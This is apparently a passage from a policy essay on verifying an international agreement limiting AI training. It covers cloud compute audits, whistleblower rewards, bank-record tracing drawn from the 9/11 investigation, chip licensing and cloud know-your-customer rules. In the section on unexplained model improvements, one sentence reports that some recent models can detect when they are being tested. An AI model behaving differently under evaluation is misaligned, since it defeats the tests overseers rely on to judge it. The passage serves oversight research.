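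Most of these methods are not ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research first, and they described a data centre that rival states would both trust to re-run work as "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, similarly concludes that chip features, network devices and power sensors could each eventually provide separate evidence of compliance, but that violators could probably get around them until there is substantial progress. In the meantime, Scher and Thiergart suggest replacing missing technology with physical access, such as inspectors inside the data centre, which companies would find more intrusive.

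### Auditing the capacity that cloud companies supply

When a customer rents compute, the cloud company already keeps some of the records an inspector would want. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which the provider collects its allocation logs and bills, calculates how much compute each customer has used, checks the total against the hours it billed, and reports the results twice a year. The calculation is:

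FLOP = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

A customer that rented 1,000 H100s for 30 days and achieved 40% of their peak speed would have used

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10⁶) × 1,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is almost exactly the lowest threshold in the published proposals. If the provider doesn't measure the share of peak achieved, it has to assume one. At 30% the total would be about 0.8 × 10²⁴ and at 50% about 1.3 × 10²⁴, so the assumption alone could decide whether the customer appeared to have broken the rule.

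The audits would reveal considerably more than bank records about a customer who claims to be training software to read medical scans. The bank sees a $2 million cloud bill, while the auditor can see that the customer bought enough computing for a forbidden run.

An auditor who knows how much compute a customer used still doesn't know what it was for. The customer may have lawfully used 10²⁴ FLOP to serve an existing model to the public. Inspectors could use the audit to decide which customers to examine, and the provider could then use readings like those collected by Rahman and Tajdari to find out whether the chips had been used for training.

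Customers can also use several providers, none of which sees the total. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest a system for sharing information among cloud companies, similar to one that American banks use against financial crime. Because reports come only every six months, a month-long run could also be over long before anybody read about it, so the audits might work better for investigating and punishing violations than for interrupting them.

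No such audit system exists yet. But the American rule on remote access that took effect in November limits how much compute data centres may supply to certain Chinese-owned customers, so some providers now have a reason to do this accounting.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A company's model weights, training data and code are among its most valuable property, and a government may regard them as military secrets. Companies will resist inspections that could expose these to competitors, and rival states will suspect each other's inspectors of spying.

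Power readings and approximate chip locations expose the least confidential information. Power readings contain no weights or data, and a chip's approximate location is hardly a secret if its owner has already declared the site. Re-running declared work exposes the most, because inspectors need the code and data to do it. Less intrusive checks are easier for companies to accept, but they leave more doubt about what the chips were doing.

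Some designs try to avoid this trade-off. Hardware features called trusted execution environments let a chip run only code that both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's data. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips are secure enough to do this against a well-resourced state. Scher suggests using AI systems to review a company's code and report only whether they found forbidden research. The inspectors would depend on the reviewing system, which could make mistakes or be manipulated.

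*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that verification can concentrate information and power with whoever runs it. It recommends applying the checks only to users of thousands of chips over several months, to protect the privacy of smaller companies and university groups. This limit would also exempt some violators, since 240 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in four months.

### What the staff know

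Someone inside the company will know what the chips are for. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to detect covert projects, and both are available now.

The model for paying informants is a programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. People who report violations can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties the SEC collects, along with anonymity and protection against retaliation. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If an AI company had to pay a $5 billion penalty for covert training, a similar scheme would give the informant between $500 million and $1.5 billion, which few employees could expect to earn by keeping quiet. For people in countries that punish informants, Scher suggests offering asylum to them and their families.

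The chance that somebody reports a project grows with the number of people who know about it. If each of them had a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 5% with five people, 10% with ten and 63% with 100. In the earlier example of a company weighing a $1 billion gain against a $5 billion loss, breaking the law became unprofitable when the chance of being caught reached about 17%. At these rates, 19 people who know about the project would be enough to reach that level.

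The 1% figure is invented, and people who join a secret project are probably more loyal than average. Some engineers may also work on part of a forbidden run without knowing it is forbidden. Scher suggests teaching researchers the rules and requiring five or more employees from different divisions to regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. The statements would do little to stop a determined company, but they would make it harder for a few senior people to hide such research from everyone else.

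Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows with staff at chemical sites. They may give inconsistent accounts of what a team was doing. Lie detectors would add little, since scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening.

Inspectors could also track where skilled researchers work. The group is small, so inspectors could notice if several of them joined an oil company or a private laboratory with no products. A covert developer from outside the AI industry would struggle to avoid this, because it would have to recruit from the same group. An established AI company could avoid it easily, because its staff could move to the forbidden project without changing employer. Koopmanschap and Barten found such monitoring in only two of the eight proposals they compared. It is also among the most intrusive options, since it would follow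 thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, and Scher warns that governments could misuse verification measures for political repression.

Scher proposes permanent on-site auditors for companies already under supervision. The US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Unlike an accountant who visits once a year, an auditor who sat among the engineers would hear about a large training run in the ordinary course of work.

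### Models that improve without an explanation

A forbidden run might also be detectable from the model it produces. If an agreement restricted both compute and research, AI systems should improve slowly or not at all. A new model much better than the company's declared work could explain would be suspicious, so Scher suggests that outsiders test models regularly.

The test works only if the developer releases the model or lets inspectors see it, and a company could keep a forbidden model for its own use. It is also hard to say how much improvement is suspicious, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from its compute and training data, and some recent models can detect when they are being tested. Scher therefore treats an unexplained improvement as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

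The gain might also come from better methods. About half of the innovations in the research that Scher cites needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total, which is a thousandth of the lowest threshold for a banned run. Satellites, electricity records and chip-hour accounts would be almost useless for detecting research on this scale, so inspectors would have to rely on the people involved. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group that wanted to confirm its results would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice.

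Automation will also weaken the human signals. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement is in force. A project that needs 100 researchers today might then need five, which in the example above would cut the chance of a report in a year from 63% to 5%. An AI system might report forbidden work if its developer had trained it to, but a covert developer would have no reason to train it that way.

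### Which signals cover which developers

The table applies these signals to the developers that banks are most likely to miss, and also to small research groups. Its entries are judgements that assume an agreement is in force, with a chip registry and checks on computing that work. The last column gives the situation in which inspectors would have the least evidence.

| Profile | Registry and location checks | Satellites and electricity records | Workload verification | Cloud audits | Staff and informants | Weakest cover |
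|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company with an undeclared project | Confirm only that its chips are declared | Nothing unusual to find | Strong for large runs | Only for rented chips | Strong, because many people would know | A small run within a very large fleet |
| Cash-rich company in another industry | Strong for new chips | Strong for a large site | Strong at a declared site | Only for rented chips | Strong, because it must recruit specialists | An undeclared site well below 10 MW |
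| Wealthy person's private laboratory | Strong for new chips, patchy for old ones | Weak, as the site would probably be small | None at an undeclared site | Only for rented chips | Moderate, with few insiders | A small site with older chips |
| Customer renting compute | Nothing about the customer | Nothing about the customer | Strong if the provider takes part | Moderate | Weak, with few insiders | Work divided among providers that do not share records |
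| Company repurposing its own chips | Strong if sales records go back far enough | Moderate, depending on size | Strong at a declared site, because it can detect the change | None | Moderate | Older chips missing from the registry |
| State project using domestic banks and chips | Weak for chips made at home | Strong for a large site | None at a secret site | None | Depends on defectors and foreign intelligence | A medium-sized secret site |
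| Small group doing forbidden research | Almost none | None | Only if it uses monitored chips | Almost none | The only likely source | Nearly everywhere |

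## What financial records can still contribute

An employee's report, a cloud audit or a gap in the chip registry could lead inspectors to suspect a company of covert training. Its bank records would then be valuable even if no payment had ever looked odd. Finding an unknown violator requires payments that differ from everyone else's, but tracing a known suspect requires only accurate records under its name. An openly financed developer pays ordinary suppliers from its own accounts, so it is hard to find by searching payments but unusually easy to trace once it is suspected.

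### Two hijackers whose names the government knew

No bank had a reason to report the 9/11 hijackers, but investigators could have used bank records to trace two of them, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, whom American agencies already suspected of belonging to al-Qaeda. Both had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks and used them until 10 September. According to the 9/11 Commission's staff, they paid for hotel rooms with debit cards, so the FBI could have located them if it had obtained the records fast enough.

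The same records would have led to other hijackers. On 27 August al-Hazmi used his debit card to buy tickets on Flight 77 for himself and his brother Salem. He and Hani Hanjour, who piloted the plane after the hijacking, had opened savings accounts at the same bank at the same time and given the same address. In July al-Hazmi had done the same with Majed Moqed at another bank. These payments and forms connected all five men who hijacked Flight 77. Banks have little reason to suspect customers who share an address, because friends and relatives often live together, but the shared addresses would have been much more useful to an investigator who already suspected al-Hazmi.

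This reconstruction is hypothetical, and the 9/11 Commission's staff doubted that it would have worked in 2001. An agent would not have known which of thousands of banks to ask, and banks usually took a long time to answer a subpoena, often on paper. FinCEN can now send names to banks under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which removed much of this difficulty. Banks must reply within two weeks, or sometimes within two days in an emergency. One agent told the staff about a terrorism case in which ordinary methods had found two accounts and the new system found 19 more. This single example, from someone who used the system, doesn't show how often such requests succeed.

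### Tracing a suspected AI project

An engineer who works remotely might report that a software company is training a forbidden model but not know where the chips are. The company's payment records could help inspectors find them.

| Payments to | What investigators could learn | What they could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers and server manufacturers | Who supplied the hardware, and roughly how much | Obtain invoices with serial numbers and delivery addresses |
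| Landlords and builders | The address of an undeclared site | Visit it |
| Electricity suppliers | Which supplier serves the site | Obtain meter readings and estimate the number of chips |
| Cloud providers | Where the company rents compute | Obtain usage logs |
| Employees and contractors | Who works there, and who has left | Interview them |
| Affiliated companies | Businesses that share its money, directors or address | Trace their payments too |

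Physical searches miss small sites, but tracing payments depends much less on a site's size. At about one kilowatt per chip, 240 H100s would use 2.1 million kilowatt-hours a year, costing about $170,000 at eight cents each. An investigator who had the company's name would only need to notice the regular electricity payments and ask the supplier which address they were for.

Financial tracing can also help clear people who are falsely accused. The 9/11 Commission's staff reported that the FBI's financial tracking helped to clear some people wrongly accused of terrorism. A rival or a resentful former employee might likewise falsely accuse an AI company of covert training. If the company owned few chips and spent less than $1 million in total over several years, it could hardly have paid the roughly $2 million needed to rent compute for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

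Financial records would add less about an established AI company that used its declared chips, because they would lead inspectors to buildings they already visited. Payroll and transfers to affiliates might still identify people to interview. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 H100s would also be over before most banks had answered a request, because it takes about three days. On 240 H100s, the same run takes four months, which might leave time to intervene.

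Investigators would also need legal powers. Under the American system, a bank can confirm only that a suspect is a customer unless investigators have a subpoena or similar order. An agreement would therefore have to give investigators legal grounds to demand transaction records and require member states to answer one another's requests quickly. It would also need to limit leaks. In 2003 the *New York Post* learned of an FBI request in a terrorism case and called the suspects about it. A developer that received such a call could delete its logs before inspectors arrived.

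### Closing the routes that need secrecy

Bank controls also affect how people try to break the law. The 9/11 Commission's staff observed that most drug dealers and launderers know it is dangerous to put large amounts of cash through an American bank. They smuggle it across the border, use less regulated businesses or split it among dozens of accounts, and each of these methods takes time or money.

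These alternatives are poorly suited to a covert AI project. Server manufacturers and cloud providers normally expect a bank transfer from a company, and even a small project needs millions of dollars, so criminal groups and concealed backers would find it hard to avoid the banks' checks. The easiest remaining route would be for a company with lawful money and a known owner to pay in its own name.

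Bank controls help inspectors by making covert developers work through real companies. A real company has an address, directors, staff and assets that a court can seize. Authorities can add it to a list of chip owners, inspect it and revoke its permission to operate. Without bank controls, inspectors would also have to look for developers that existed only as a chain of nominees.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Prosecutors say that an intermediary bought $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers in two years while banks were already looking for export violations, so bank controls leave some hidden routes open. Violators might also move to countries where banks check little, or work for a government that protects them. If the controls did work, the remaining violators would be those that banks are least able to recognise. A fall in suspicious activity reports (SARs) about AI companies could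 then mean either that fewer companies were breaking the rules or that banks saw nothing odd in the remaining violators' transactions.

### Licences instead of questions about purpose

Governments could require a licence for large purchases of compute, so that banks and sellers would not have to judge what the compute is for. The buyer would apply to a public authority and declare its owners, sites and planned use. A seller would then check whether the buyer had a valid licence, much as a pharmacist checks a prescription. Sellers are better placed than banks to do this because they know what they are selling, but a bank could make the same check before sending a large payment to a known chip supplier.

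American sellers currently have to judge which sales need checking. In its export guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells them to make enquiries when they see a warning sign, such as equipment with the wrong voltage for its stated destination. Without a warning sign, they generally have no duty to "go behind" what the customer tells them. An openly financed developer would give them no warning sign. A licensing rule would require a check on every large sale, even if nothing looked wrong.

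Section 1960 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to run a money-transmitting business without a required state licence, even if all the money is legitimate and the owner did not know about the requirement. Prosecutors don't have to show what the customers were paying for. Similarly, if buying 1,000 chips without a licence were an offence, prosecutors could prove it with an invoice and a search of the licence register, without evidence that the buyer intended to train a forbidden model.

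Export controls can also depend on a buyer's status. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May under which a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence for advanced chips even if it operates outside China. The seller has to establish where the parent company is headquartered, which is much easier than predicting what the subsidiary will compute.

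Some overseas data centres can obtain approval in advance. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), approved centres had to report twice a year which chips had been received, when and by whom, and describe their current compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's criteria for approval included good security, a record or credible plan of compliance with export law, and no ties to certain foreign military or intelligence bodies. Licences can also require buyers to check their customers. For some chip exports to China, terms published in the Federal Register (2026) in January require "rigorous" checks against unauthorised remote access.

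A broader system would meet resistance. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing framework for advanced chips. Industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the government formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

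### What a licence would catch

If buying Nvidia chips had required a licence, Janford, the Tampa company that allegedly bought them for export to China, would have had to explain to a licensing authority why a realty company needed them. If it had tried to buy them without a licence, the seller could have refused the order immediately, without anyone first having to trace the money from China.

A company that tried to avoid the licensing requirement might create a pattern that banks know how to find. If the rule applied to any purchase of more than 16 H100s, a buyer that wanted 240 without a licence would have to make at least 15 purchases. Connected companies making a series of purchases just below the limit would resemble dealers who split their cash deposits. An honest company would have little reason to split its purchases, especially if licences were easy to obtain. Governments could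 also make deliberate splitting an offence.

Licensing would also penalize lies about purpose. At present, a false explanation to a bank may be discovered only if someone examines the account. A licence application would be a signed statement to a public authority, and knowingly making a false one could itself be a crime. The fake leases that defendants allegedly supplied to Super Micro's compliance staff would then be evidence of an offence even if investigators never learned what the servers had computed.

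The earlier example of 10,000 large buyers, five of them covert developers, shows how this could improve a search. Suppose two of the five have no licence, and 1% of the 9,995 honest buyers have let theirs expire or made a mistake in the paperwork. The check would identify about 102 buyers, of whom two would be violators:

2 ÷ (2 + 100) = 0.02, or about 2%.

That is roughly 40 times the 0.05% chance after an ordinary bank alert. Most of the honest buyers could fix the problem by renewing their licence, without an inspection. The numbers are invented, and the result depends mainly on how many violators fail to get a licence.

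### What a licence would miss

The other three violators in the example have licences. They could be established AI companies that gave accurate information about their owners, sites and lawful products when they applied, then used some of their declared chips for a forbidden run. Their banks and suppliers would find the licences valid.

A licence might even reduce scrutiny of such a company. If a bank's analyst questioned an unusually large payment to a server manufacturer, a government licence for that purchase would probably be enough to close the alert. Licensing therefore makes sense only if the licensing authority also checks how the owner uses the chips, or can rely on inspectors who do.

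A firm could apply truthfully and change its purpose after buying its chips, so licences would also need a duty to report changes of use, like the one in the American rule on remote access.

A licence to buy chips would not cover hardware that a company bought before the law took effect, so governments would also have to license ownership, which would be close to a chip registry with penalties.

### Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

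A licence for buying chips would not cover a customer that rents compute. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government adapt the identity checks used in banking. Cloud providers would identify customers above a compute threshold, keep records, watch for fraud and report any customers that matched a government description of high risk. Providers could use billing records to work out which customers were above the threshold, without looking at customers' data.

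Egan and Heim point out that renting out chips has an important advantage over selling them, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government cannot take back a chip or control its use after export. They also suggest that the scheme could eventually cover companies that use their own compute. That would bring in established AI developers, but they would be checking and reporting on themselves, so for them the scheme would work better as a duty to keep records for outside inspectors.

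In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). American cloud providers would have had to verify their foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs by them. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, providers would also have had to identify foreign individuals who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. If a provider could not verify someone, it would have had to act, for example by closing the account. These identity checks closely resemble a bank's and would have helped mainly against hidden owners, while the reporting duty was aimed at what customers used the computing for.

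Critics of the rule raised objections that would also apply to an international scheme. ITIF, a technology think tank, argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had not shown the rule would work, and that foreign customers might lose trust in American providers. The i2Coalition, a trade association of mostly small and medium-sized firms, complained in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that the vague definitions could cover almost any online service. An article in Lawfare raised concerns about privacy and about American law reaching into other countries. A high compute threshold would resolve much of the complaint about scope, because few small hosting companies rent out hundreds of advanced chips. It would not resolve the concern about foreign trust, but an international agreement might ease that by applying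 the same rule everywhere.

The proposal had still not become law in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. In January 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced the U.S. House of Representatives bill *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), which would order the Commerce Department to impose identity checks within 180 days. This suggests the department had not done so by then.

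Congress has considered two related bills. The Remote Access Security Act would restrict foreign access to advanced chips through the cloud. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). It still needed Senate approval, and Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) lists supporters there from both parties. In June, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a bill to let cloud companies report suspected foreign misuse. Current law generally prohibits companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*.

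A bank must report suspicious customers but learns little about their computing, while a cloud provider that has the usage records may break the law by disclosing them voluntarily.

| Measure | Which customers it concerns | Legal state |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme, 2023 | Anyone above a compute threshold | Research proposal |
| Commerce Department rule, 2024 | Foreign customers and their foreign owners | Proposed, not adopted by March 2025 |
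| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users of controlled chips | Passed by the House in January 2026 |
| Gottheimer's identity-check bill, 2026 | Foreign customers of American providers | Introduced |
| Gottheimer and Moolenaar's reporting bill, 2026 | Suspected foreign misusers | Introduced |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access, 2026 | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country | In force since 19 November |

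The November rule is an export control on chips for data centres, but it comes closest to a working know-your-customer system for compute. Morrison Foerster notes that it counts compute across "linked" data centres, those networked to operate as a unit, so a provider cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work among them. Data centres already serving the affected companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

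But all the American measures in the table concern foreign users, so an American company that rented chips from an American provider for a forbidden run would fall outside their main checks. An international agreement would have to cover domestic customers too, and let providers tell each other about customers who use several of them. Egan and Heim recommend that the government publish guidance on how providers can share information without breaking antitrust law.

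### Matching payments with chip records

Payment records could also help inspectors check the chip registry. Suppose customs records show that a distributor imported 1,000 H100s, but the registry lists buyers for only 760. The distributor says the other 240 are in a warehouse. Its bank records show that a company with no registered chips paid it $7.5 million, about the 2025 price of 240 H100s. Inspectors could then ask that company where the chips are.

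A distributor's sales ledger would normally be more direct evidence of chip sales than bank records. But the distributor could falsify its ledger or fill its warehouse with replicas, whereas it cannot alter bank records. Bank records can also show that somebody other than the registered owner paid for a set of chips, which may indicate a concealed backer. However, if an established AI company bought, paid for and registered its chips correctly, its records would match in every database, regardless of what it trained.

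There could be many false alarms. If mistakes in serial numbers, dates or addresses affected 0.1% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, inspectors would have about 20,200 discrepancies to explain. That is 84 times the number of chips needed for a four-month run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Most mistakes would probably be scattered among many owners, so inspectors could start with buyers missing several chips.

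Names are a poor way to match records. One large financial institution told the 9/11 Commission's staff that New York City alone had 85 people called Mohamed Atta, the name of the leading hijacker. Company registration numbers and chip serial numbers would cause far fewer mistaken matches if invoices and customs forms included them.

Matching would also concentrate sensitive information. The staff considered a proposal to let counterterrorism officials search private financial data directly. The system would have hidden names until a search found a suspect, and logged who had looked at what. The staff thought it could be extremely useful, but it would have needed major technical improvements and sweeping changes to the law. A search limited to large payments for AI hardware and cloud services would involve thousands of companies but few private individuals. Those companies would still worry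 about rivals learning their suppliers, prices and plans for expansion, particularly if foreign inspectors could see the data.

Governments could reduce this risk by leaving the records with the customs service, the registry and the banks, and giving an inspector only the entries that fail to match. But an inspector who saw one company's discrepancy might not see that the company shared a director or an address with another, the kind of connection that linked the hijackers of Flight 77.
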